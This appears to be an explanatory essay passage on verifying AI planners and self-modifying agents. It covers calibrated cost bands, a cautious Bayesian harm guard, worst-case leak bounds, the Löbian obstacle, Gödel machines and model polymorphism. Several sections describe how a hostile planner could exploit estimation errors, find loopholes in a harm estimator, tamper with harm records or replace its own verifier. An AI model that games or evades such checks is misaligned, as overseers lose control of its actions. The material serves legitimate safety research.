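CGPA's model estimates the remaining cost and gives a spread that indicates its uncertainty. The researchers ran the fallback from 408 states to find the true costs, then divided each estimate's error by its spread. For a 90% band, they chose a multiplier large enough that the multiplied spread covered the error in about 90% of these states. In the battery task, the multiplier was 4.3, so the model's own spread was far too narrow. The resulting bands contained the true cost in 90.0% of new test states in the battery task and 91.7% in a second task, controlling the heating and cooling of buildings.

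The method does not require an accurate model, but the new states must be exchangeable with the calibration states, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would not change the probabilities. Here the calibration states came from runs of the fallback, but a planner can lead the system to states that the fallback rarely visits.

A guarantee for a whole run also requires much wider bands. In a 24-step run, the estimate may have to be within its band at 25 states. For 95% confidence that all 25 are, the paper's theorem requires each band to hold with probability 1 − 0.05/25 = 99.8%. The reported 80% and 90% bands are too narrow, and 408 calibration states are too few to compute a 99.8% band. Such a band allows an error rate of 0.2%, but the lowest rate that can be guaranteed with n states is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.24% here. The experiments show that the estimates work well in practice,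 but they don't establish the theorem's guarantee for a whole run.

### What CGPA achieved in experiments

The researchers tested CGPA on household batteries, on heating and cooling in several buildings, and on choosing which power stations to run. They express regret as a share of the fallback's cost, so a regret of 0.05 means a cost 5% higher than the fallback's.

With a simple forecast as its planner, the battery system had a regret of 0.445 when it accepted every feasible action. The learned cost test reduced this to 0.0063 and still avoided 60% of solver calls. Adding the calibrated bands made the regret too small to distinguish from zero, but the system then avoided only 37% of calls.

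They also used six language models as planners for the battery, without training any of them for the task. "Direct" means that the system simply followed the model's plans:

| Model | Direct runs with violations | Direct regret | Regret with CGPA | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.421 | 0.068 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0.353 | 0.061 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.349 | 0.032 | 65.5% |
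| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 0.362 | 0.094 | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 200.0 | 0.020 | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | 20.38 | 0.032 | 66.7% |

With CGPA, none of the models caused a violation. The largest Gemma model broke constraints in 98% of its direct runs, so a larger model was not necessarily safer. A planner trained by reinforcement learning had a regret of 0.503 on its own and 0.074 with CGPA.

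A planner can also do better than the fallback. When the researchers trained a planner on battery data from one season and tested it on 18 days from another, the system cost less than the fallback solver alone on 15 of those days. This is possible because the solver replans at every step, and its decisions aren't always the best over a whole day.

For the power stations, Qwen3-8B made each run 2.96 times as fast on average, with an average regret of 2.1%, and cut the total time for all 50 runs by a factor of 2.02. These results used a tolerance of 15%. A simple rule that proposes leaving the same stations on cut the total time by a factor of 1.79 with a tolerance of only 4%. With the same 4% tolerance, Qwen did only slightly better, cutting it by a factor of 1.85. Some runs were worse than the 2.1% average regret suggests, and the worst cost 15.5% more than the fallback.

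### A cautious Bayesian guard

CGPA relies on exact constraints. When designers can't write an exact test for harm, they have to estimate its probability too. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard for this situation. The guard corresponds to the verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI, but it uses many possible world models, or theories, instead of one.

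The guard starts by giving each theory a probability, called its prior. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the others. The updated probability is called the posterior. For each proposed action, the guard finds the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory predicts, and rejects the action if that probability is over the limit.

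Suppose the limit is 1% and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.87%, so a guard that used the average would allow the action. A cautious guard rejects the action if it treats either B or C as plausible.

The guard ranks the theories by posterior and counts a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. With α = 5%, B counts but C doesn't, because C's posterior of 1% is less than 5% of the combined 100%.

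This guard is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior:

1. Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share price that never rises on average. The chance that such a share ever becomes 20 times as expensive is at most 1 in 20, and the same is true of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior.
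2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore always stays above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible.
3. The guard uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories, which is then at least the true probability of harm.

The guarantee covers every action at every step, even if the data points influence one another. There is also a version for independent data, in which the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. That version doesn't specify how much data is enough.

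The guarantee can require extreme caution. Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and "died" if its reward was too high, so its goal conflicted with its safety. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%, to be 95% sure of safety. The guard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and the agent died often when α was close to 1. In between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average.

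Even when the guard used the true theory, the agent often died under a risk limit of 10% per action, because the risk builds up over a run.

The guard also depends on accurate records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and a second predicts when the system records it. The data can't distinguish between them until the records are wrong. If α is small enough, both theories count as plausible, and the guard can block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory predicts that tampering causes harm. Once someone has tampered with the records, however, the data will favour the second theory.

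### Uncertain facts about an agent's actions

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different kind of risk, for software agents that must follow rules such as "never send sensitive data outside the company". The rule is exact, but the system relies on a detector that can make mistakes to determine whether a file is sensitive.

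In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and tries to send it to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these facts were independent, the chance of leaking sensitive data would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% from file A, and 27.2% from at least one of the two files.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that file A contains. The chance that A is sensitive and the tool fails could then be as high as 10%, the smaller of the two probabilities. If this never coincides with B being sensitive, the total risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this worst case. If the system blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more, their method stops the agent, while the calculation that assumes independence lets it continue.

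Calculating the exact worst case quickly becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, so the method tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst-case risk but provably never underestimates it.

On a set of 197 command-line tasks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. A method that assumed independence blocked 60–70% of them, depending on the limit. The new method took an average of 0.22 seconds per task. The evaluation used randomly generated error rates for the detectors and tools, and it left out tasks that were too complex for the exact calculation. The results show that the fast bound is close to the exact one on small problems, but they don't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

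The worst-case bound may become too pessimistic to be useful over a long run. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the bound reaches 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. Designers can lower the bound if they know how the facts are related, but otherwise the agent may have to stop and ask a person.

### When the planner looks for estimation errors

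The four approaches rely on different assumptions, and a planner could undermine each of them in a different way:

| Approach | What it limits | Main assumption | What a planner could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues' test | Chance of adopting a policy below a set level | The world behaves as it did in the data | Repeated attempts, or access to the test data |
| CGPA | Extra cost compared with the fallback | Calibration states resemble the states reached | States where the estimate is wrong |
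| Bengio and colleagues' guard | Chance of harm from an action | The true theory has a large enough prior | Errors in the estimated posterior, or false records of harm |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method | Chance of breaking a rule | Measured error rates still apply | Inputs on which the tools fail |

Even a planner with no hostile aims can exploit estimation errors by choosing the plan that looks best. Suppose 100 plans each cost 10% more than the fallback, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest one will typically be about 12.5 points too low, so that plan appears to cost 2.5% less than the fallback.

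Thomas and colleagues' test can handle this, because the planner has to choose its candidate before anyone looks at the test data. A hostile planner has at most a δ chance of getting a bad policy through on each attempt. Designers who want to limit the total risk to 5% over 1,000 attempts can set δ to 0.005% and use fresh test data each time. Each test then needs only about three times as much data as with δ = 5%, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Collecting 1,000 sets of test data may still be impractical.

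CGPA's calibration is harder to protect in this way, because the planner influences which states the system reaches. Designers could calibrate on states the planner has visited, but it might behave differently during calibration. In the power-station task, the researchers tested a planner that knew how the whole system worked and tried to make the system as expensive as possible to run. When they put no limits on this planner, the coverage of CGPA's nominal cost limit fell from 100% to zero, but the planner still caused no violations.

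Bengio and colleagues' guard is safe in theory whichever actions the planner proposes, because its guarantee covers all of them at once. But in practice a neural network would probably have to estimate the posteriors, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that tools fail independently of what an attacker does. That assumption is reasonable if the tools read only trusted files, but less so if the planner can write the text that a detector judges.

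Neither of these methods backs up its estimates with an exact check, so an underestimate can lead directly to harm. Designers can reduce this risk by forbidding more than necessary, for example by letting an agent send files only to addresses on a fixed list.

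## Approving a successor built on the same design

Estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether to replace the system's own program. Suppose the planner proposes to install a successor with a new planner, verifier and fallback policy. Later plans would then have to pass only the new verifier, so one bad replacement can remove every protection at once. A system that keeps improving itself may also replace its program many times. If each replacement has an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 300 replacements is about 95%.

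In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to consider proofs: the risk doesn't grow with the number of replacements. If the axioms are true, every replacement with a valid proof is safe, so a 1% chance that the axioms are flawed is still a 1% chance after 300 replacements. He adds that self-modification, at least at first, takes place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than most environments.

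Agents that approve the construction of very similar agents are called "tiling" agents because they create a repeating pattern. Fallenstein and Soares study tiling in a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent treats its later versions as part of its environment and has to justify even the decision to leave its program unchanged. AIXI, by contrast, assumes that its later versions will maximize expected utility.

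### The successor proof

Suppose the system has observed o and is considering an action a that installs the successor. The successor will observe o′ and then take the action π′(o′). Let q be the probability that something goes wrong and the successor never acts in this way, and let F be the expected utility if that happens. P′(o′) is the probability that the successor gets to act and observes o′, and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if it then takes action a′.

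The current system's verifying theory is T and the successor's is T′. To approve the successor, T has to prove four things, where the sums run over every possible o′:

- The value equation. The action's value depends on what the successor will do: EU(o, a) = qF + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).
- The fallback condition. If the successor always fell back, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback: qF + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).
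- The code condition. For every o′, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which T′ proves EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).
- The reflection principle. If T′ proves an inequality of this kind, the inequality is true.

The code condition and the reflection principle imply that, whatever the successor observes, its action is worth at least as much as its fallback action. So replacing the fallback actions in the fallback condition with the successor's real actions cannot decrease the left side. By the value equation, the new left side equals EU(o, a). Therefore EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), which is the target theorem.

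Designers use the same reasoning to trust the original system, but here the system has to carry it out inside T. The proof doesn't depend on how the new planner works, so if the proof succeeded, a system could approve a successor whose planner was far more capable than its own.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot's old fallback policy is worth 0.55 and nothing can go wrong with the installation, so that q is 0:

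| Next observation | Probability | Value of new fallback action | Value of successor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.66 (falls back) |
| Blocked aisle | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 (carries out a proved plan) |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The current robot can calculate the new fallback's value because the fallback is a simple rule. It may be unable to calculate what the successor will achieve, because the new planner may find plans that the current robot's planner never would. But each of the successor's actions is worth at least as much as the corresponding fallback action, so the successor is worth at least 0.60, which is more than 0.55.

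### When the rewrite can fail

Fallenstein and Soares assume the value equation. Soares derives it from a causal graph in which the current agent is a node that can program another node, A′. Installing the successor means making A′ behave like the program π′. In the first version of his proof, T has to prove that this happens with probability 1. His other three requirements are a fallback condition, a code condition and a reflection principle. The successor's code can differ from the current agent's, as long as T proves that the successor acts only on its fallback or on a proof.

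Botworld, the simulated grid of robots, is an example of a world that meets the requirements about the environment. Soares turns it into a causal graph with nodes for each square and each robot, including a separate node for every tick of a robot's processor. A robot's program with enough information about the rules can prove that it will successfully set the robot's program for the next step, whether the robot stays in its square or moves to a neighbouring one. If the robot can build a new robot in its square, the program can prove the same about setting the new robot's program.

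Outside such a simulation, nobody can guarantee that a rewrite will work. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents that try to control the same node. He therefore relaxes the requirement by including failed rewrites in the fallback condition:

(chance of failure × value after a failed rewrite) + (chance of success × value of new fallback) ≥ value of old fallback

As an illustration, suppose the old fallback is worth 0.55, the new one is worth 0.60, and a failed rewrite leaves the robot worth 0.20:

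| Chance of failure | Calculation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.58 | Passes |
| 12.5% | 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.875 × 0.60 | 0.55 | Just passes |
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 | 0.52 | Fails |

A rewrite that fails this test may still be worthwhile. If the new planner's plans raised the successor's value to 0.66, a rewrite with a 20% chance of failure would have an expected value of 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.66 ≈ 0.57. The current robot can't count on that gain, because the proof guarantees only that the new planner does no harm.

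Designers can also reduce the harm from failed rewrites. If a robot returned to its old fallback policy whenever an installation failed, and doing so was still worth 0.55, the successor would pass at any failure rate. Returning to the whole old system would be harder to justify, because the robot would have to prove that its old planner and verifier do at least as well as the old fallback, and that proof needs a reflection principle for T.

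### Löb's theorem

A more reliable rewrite makes the fallback condition easier to meet but doesn't help with the reflection principle, which is purely a matter of logic.

The verifier doesn't need a reflection principle to accept an ordinary proposal, because it can check a finished proof whose last line is the target theorem. The successor's proofs don't exist yet, so the current system can establish only that the successor will have some proof in T′ for any plan it carries out. The reflection principle lets the current system conclude that the proved sentence is true without checking the proof.

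The obvious choice is to give the successor the same theory, so that T′ = T. T then has to prove its own reflection principle. Fallenstein and Soares note that we can construct such a theory by adding the principle to ZFC as a set of axioms. These axioms refer to the theory they belong to, which is possible because of a standard result, the diagonal lemma.

The resulting theory is inconsistent:

1. One of the axioms states that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
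2. T also proves that 0 is not 1.
3. T therefore proves that T does not prove 0 = 1. In other words, T proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.

The successor proof uses the principle only for comparisons between the successor's actions and its fallback, not for 0 = 1. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out even this narrower use.

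Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory T that contains enough arithmetic. In words, if T proves "if T proves this sentence, then the sentence is true", then T proves the sentence itself. In symbols, let □φ stand for "T proves φ", and let T ⊢ φ mean that T does prove φ. Then:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

We can derive this from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.
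2. Add not-φ to T as an axiom, and call the new theory S. S is consistent, because if not-φ led to a contradiction, T would prove φ.
3. S proves □φ → φ and not-φ, so it proves that T does not prove φ.
4. S can reproduce the reasoning in step 2, so it proves that S is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, S is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts step 2. So T must prove φ after all.

Suppose the robot's theory contained the reflection principle only for comparisons with the new fallback. In a clear aisle, the new fallback action is worth 0.66, and circling the warehouse all day is worth 0.05. One instance of the principle would be that if the theory proves circling is at least as good as the fallback action, then circling is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, the theory would prove that circling is at least as good, so a hostile planner would have a valid proof for circling all day. The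 same would apply to every other action, and as Fallenstein and Soares point out, the theory would prove that the new fallback is the worst possible policy.

### Why ZFC leaves the successor unapproved

ZFC avoids this trouble because, if it is consistent, it does not prove its own reflection principle. If both systems use ZFC, the current one may be able to prove the value equation, the fallback condition and the code condition, but the last step of the successor proof is missing. Because of this gap, known as the Löbian obstacle, the planner has no proof to submit, so the verifier rejects the successor and the robot falls back.

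The robot may therefore have to turn down an obviously good replacement, one with the same verifier but a better fallback and planner. Designers who believe that ZFC is sound can see that the replacement is safe and install it themselves. But they would have to do this for every replacement, so the robot could not improve itself without them.

In this simple model, the system could still approve the successor by brute force. It could run the successor's program on every possible observation in advance and copy each valid ZFC proof the successor produced into its own proof, without needing the reflection principle. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it prevents ZFC from proving the reflection principle only for sentences that ZFC doesn't already prove.

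This works only on a very small scale. A sensor that sends 100 bits has about 10^30 possible observations. Testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 40 trillion years and would cover only the successor's first decision. The current system would also have to do all of the successor's planning before installing it, which largely defeats the purpose of a better planner. The successor proof was attractive because it covers every observation at once.

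A system can use the successor proof if the successor's theory is weaker than its own, but then each replacement has a weaker theory than the last.

### The procrastination paradox

Refusing to approve a successor can be the right decision. Fallenstein and Soares return to the agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it keeps the same program and faces the same choice at the next step.

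If the agent trusts its own later proofs, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting still leads to a press. Either way the button eventually gets pressed, so waiting now does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

It is easy to express in the suggester-verifier design. There is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out. The fallback is to press the button. Let π be the action that the agent's program actually chooses, and define the two values as follows:

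- EU(press) = 1
- EU(wait) = EU(π), because the agent will run the same program at the next step.

If T contains its own reflection principle, the planner can prove that waiting is acceptable:

1. By the agent's code, π is either to press the button or an action for which T proves EU(π) ≥ EU(press).
2. If π is to press the button, then EU(π) = 1.
3. If π is some other action, the reflection principle implies that EU(π) ≥ EU(press) = 1.
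4. In both cases EU(π) ≥ 1, so EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

This is the target theorem for waiting, so the verifier accepts the proposal. At the next step the planner submits the same proof again. The definition of EU doesn't reveal the mistake, because once the agent always waits, the second equation reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true for any value of EU(wait).

In the earlier version of this example, every proof was correct, and the agent waited forever only because the run had no last step. Here the value of waiting depends on what the agent does next, so an agent that never presses should count waiting as worthless. It waits only because it wrongly trusts its own later proofs.

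If the agent uses ZFC, step 3 is missing. The planner then can't use this argument to get waiting approved, so the agent falls back to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any way around the obstacle must let an agent approve good successors without letting it put off its task forever.

Giving each successor a different theory is not enough to escape the paradox. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite series of extensions of Peano arithmetic proves that the next one is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. Such theories can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they all make false claims about the ordinary numbers. One of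 these theories could prove that the agent presses the button at some step n, even though n is not a step the agent will ever reach.

Discounting makes a delayed press worth less, which blocks the informal argument that waiting is as good as pressing now. A contributor to a discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the problem as "infinite buck-passing" and thinks that discounting would probably make it possible to prove that an agent acts optimally. But a theory that contains its own reflection principle is inconsistent even with discounting, so it still proves that waiting is at least as good.

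### Agents that don't rely on proofs

The informal version of the procrastination paradox requires only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, and doesn't involve formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares cite a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but turned out to have almost the same procrastination problem as proof-based systems.

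Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve similar successors. His observation is compatible with the result about Christiano's system, because an agent can avoid the obstacle and still procrastinate.

Yudkowsky concedes that the formal model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a practical chess computer, but anyone who couldn't give it would be too confused about chess to build one.

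A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement objects that there may be billions of equally plausible models of AI, so work on any one of them is unlikely to matter, and suggests waiting until it is clearer what advanced AI will look like. He replies that researchers have to start somewhere, and that a precise model lets them say exactly what it fails to do. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the obstacle will affect real systems. That depends on whether those systems use something like proof to approve changes to themselves.

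### Gödel machines

In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, one part of the program deals with the environment and can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function.

The target theorem states that switching to the new program at a particular time has higher utility than not switching. Naming the time allows for the delay between finding the proof and making the switch. Schmidhuber gives a relaxed version that requires only equal or higher utility. Once the machine has a proof, it hands control to the new program, which may change even the axioms. The new program may also change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one.

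Schmidhuber claims that every such switch is "globally optimal". If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the utility of not switching includes any better programs that the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore shows that it is better than waiting for any of those programs. He addresses the concern that later changes could be destructive by arguing that the first proof must also take their effects into account.

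This argument is correct as long as the target theorem is true. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is enough when a finite calculation could in principle settle the comparison. Otherwise, the axioms need to be sound. "Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because it is relative to the machine's resources, its initial search method and the limits of proof. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) argues that the limits of proof should not worry us, because humans can't do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful.

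Fallenstein and Soares question whether a Gödel machine could find such proofs. In their terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. This causes two difficulties.

The first is the Löbian obstacle. If the new program is also a Gödel machine with the same theory, the current machine can't prove that the new one's later proofs will be trustworthy. This affects even modest changes. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the time it takes. But a faster search also brings later rewrites forward, which is useful only if those rewrites are improvements, and the machine would need the reflection principle to prove in general that they are. A change that only saved electricity, and left every later rewrite and its timing the same, would be easier to justify because the unknown effects of those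 rewrites would cancel out.

The second difficulty is that, to prove a plan is better than the fallback, the machine has to show that the fallback is not worth too much. When the fallback is a simple rule like "drive to the charger", the machine can work out the rule's consequences. But a Gödel machine's fallback is to keep running its own planner and verifier, and the machine can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any plan, including the best possible one if the planner happened to suggest it.

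Suppose the machine has a plan worth 0.62, and the best possible plan is worth 0.95. The machine would have to prove that staying the same is worth less than 0.62. Unless it can predict what its own planner will suggest, it can't rule out that staying the same is worth 0.95, so it can't prove that the plan is better. An inconsistent theory could also lead the machine to accept a terrible plan, but that possibility doesn't provide the upper limit on the value of staying the same that the proof needs.

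Fallenstein and Soares give this argument in a few paragraphs and don't prove that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself. In some cases it can. Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with a long set-up phase, during which it gets no reward, in a world where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof can show that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing. The new program doesn't use proofs, so the machine needs no reflection principle to trust it. No program can get more reward per step than pressing the lever gives, so any delay loses reward, even if the machine's theory is inconsistent. A warehouse robot, though, will rarely have a plan that it can prove is the best possible.

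## Proposed ways to let a verifier trust its successor

The successor proof fails at the step that needs the reflection principle, which would let the current system treat the successor's theorems as true before anyone has seen their proofs. Some proposed remedies change the successor's theory or limit the principle to certain sentences. Others replace proofs with probabilities or tests, or avoid the need for the principle.

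### A tower of theories

Löb's theorem stops a useful theory from proving its own reflection principle, but a stronger theory can prove the principle for a weaker one. The simplest remedy Fallenstein and Soares describe therefore uses a series of theories, each stronger than the last. The first, T0, is ZFC. T1 has all the axioms of T0, plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds axioms of the same kind about T1, and so on. A robot whose verifying theory is T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because the missing step of the successor proof is an axiom of T7.

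Trusting the tower requires little more than trusting ZFC. Anyone who believes that ZFC is sound should also accept T1, whose new axioms only state that ZFC's theorems are true, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Proving that all these theories are consistent requires assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal, as the usual consistency proof for ZFC already does.

But the robot can replace itself only seven times. At T0, it can still carry out ordinary plans that come with proofs, but it can't use this argument to approve another successor of the same kind. Two robots at the same level also can't approve each other's programs.

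Designers could start at level 1,000,000 instead. If only replacements use up levels, a robot that replaced its program every hour would take more than a century to run out. But in Orseau and Ring's framework, keeping the same program is also a choice that needs justifying, so a robot that made one decision a second would use up a level each time and run out in less than twelve days.

Building the tower higher doesn't remove the limit. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, note that Turing and Feferman studied towers that continue beyond all the finite levels. A robot that started just above the finite levels could wait until its first replacement to decide how many more replacements to allow. That number would still have to be finite, so the replacements would eventually run out.

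### An infinite sequence of sound theories

Fallenstein and Soares consider another of Fallenstein's results more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves a limited reflection principle for the next. The numbering now goes up, so a robot can move from T0 to T1 to T2 and so on without running out of theories.

The principle covers only claims that every natural number has some decidable property. For example, "the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps, for any n" qualifies if a program can compute what happens in the environment. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false claims of this kind, so T0 only has to prove that T1 is consistent. If each theory proved the next one fully sound, all of them would prove false claims about the natural numbers, by the theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong.

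The discounted version of the comparison test has the required form. Fallenstein and Soares say a version of the successor proof therefore works for it, though they don't give the details. A robot using this test could approve any number of replacements, each using the next theory in the sequence.

It also wouldn't procrastinate. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. If the robot waited forever, it would get 0, so the proof it accepted at the first step would have established that 0 is at least 1, which a sound theory can't prove.

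The successor can prove less than its predecessor. T0 proves that T1 is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem, T1 can't prove its own consistency. A delivery plan is unlikely to depend on that fact, so the loss may not matter much. The requirement that expected utility be computable is more restrictive. The robot also has to use the theories in this sequence, even if another theory would make useful proofs easier to find. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

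### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism lets every version use the same theory, with a count in the proof of how many updates remain. In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the necessary reasoning in the proof assistant HOL4. One of their examples is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that checks updates.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t), short for "large-cardinal assumption", mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs version v only if it has a proof, in higher-order logic (HOL), of the following:

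For every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software then proves a reflection principle. If HOL proves the statement above, then

For every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

The conclusion assumes one more cardinal than the proof did, so HOL never has to prove its own unrestricted reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, proving that principle would make HOL inconsistent.

The designers can now show that their first version, v0, is safe for any number of updates:

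1. If t is 0, no update takes place. The designers only have to verify the ordinary behaviour of v0.
2. For t + 1 updates, assume LCA(t + 1). If v0 installs some version v, it must have received a proof of the required statement about v.
3. By the reflection principle, v is safe for t updates.
4. The first update brings the total to t + 1, so v0 is safe for t + 1 updates.

The number of cardinals goes up by one in the reflection principle, but the number of remaining updates goes down by one when v replaces v0. These changes cancel out. Version v can use the same argument to approve its own successor, so the theory doesn't get weaker with each replacement.

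The designers still have to believe LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar say that ZFC plus a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinite set, is enough to construct a model of HOL in which this holds. This is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists use it fairly often. A weaker assumption still gives a limited guarantee. Designers who believe in 50 nested inaccessible cardinals, for example, can rely on the system for 50 updates.

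The guarantee also depends on how the designers define "safe". The method suits a prohibition such as "never overwrite this file", because any violation happens after some finite number of updates. A system can obey that prohibition while putting off a useful task forever, so designers who want the task done have to include a deadline in the definition.

### Implementing the reflection principle

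An inaccessible cardinal helps because it is large enough to contain a model of HOL, a collection of mathematical objects in which HOL's axioms are true. Kumar and others had already proved that every HOL theorem is true in every such model, so any sentence HOL proves is true in the model inside the cardinal.

Fallenstein and Kumar then had to show that the sentence means the same thing inside the model as outside it. Otherwise, a sentence about an operating system might be true in the model only because "overwrite" referred to something else there. They wrote a program that takes a sentence apart, proves that each part keeps its meaning, and combines the results. The program has about 1,800 lines of code and relies on about 1,000 lines of proof scripts. It can't handle sentences that mention the collection containing the model, because that collection can't contain a complete copy of itself.

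The project was partly meant to find problems that theoretical work might miss. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the most important problem came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one definition to apply to many types of object. The program had to distinguish the different uses of a definition when it copied them into the model.

The next step, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, was to build toy agents that use model polymorphism. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein still expected a self-improving Botworld agent to take several more person-years. By 2019, Kumar was a safety researcher at DeepMind (Creighton, 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*). No finished agent seems to have been published. The reflection principle has been implemented, but nobody has shown how hard it would be for an agent to find the proofs it needs, even in a world as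 simple as Botworld.

### Assertible instead of true

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different way to weaken the reflection principle. He adds a notion of assertibility to arithmetic. Roughly, a sentence is assertible if there are good grounds for claiming it. The theory can prove that its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that assertible sentences are true. An agent that acts on assertible conclusions might then accept its successor's reasoning without moving to a weaker theory.

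The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows what the agent gives up. The assertibility logic can prove that the sentence is false, but not that it is unassertible. It can prove only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be too.

The agent therefore can't rule out assertible contradictions. If one exists and the ordinary rules of logic apply to assertible sentences, then every sentence is assertible, including "circling all day is at least as good as delivering the parcel". The designers wanted a plan that is actually better than the fallback, but a successor may have a valid argument only that its plan is assertibly better. They would need some outside reason to believe that assertibility and truth agree for claims about robots and parcels.

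### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to make self-trust possible by allowing a small amount of uncertainty. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

For example, let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5":

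- If the probability of G were less than 0.5, the system would be certain of this. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would be 1.
- If the probability were more than 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so the probability would be 0.

Both cases are impossible, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system assigns probability 1 to the claim that this value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but it can't assign probability 1 to the claim that the value is exactly 0.5. The remaining uncertainty about the exact value is enough to avoid the contradiction.

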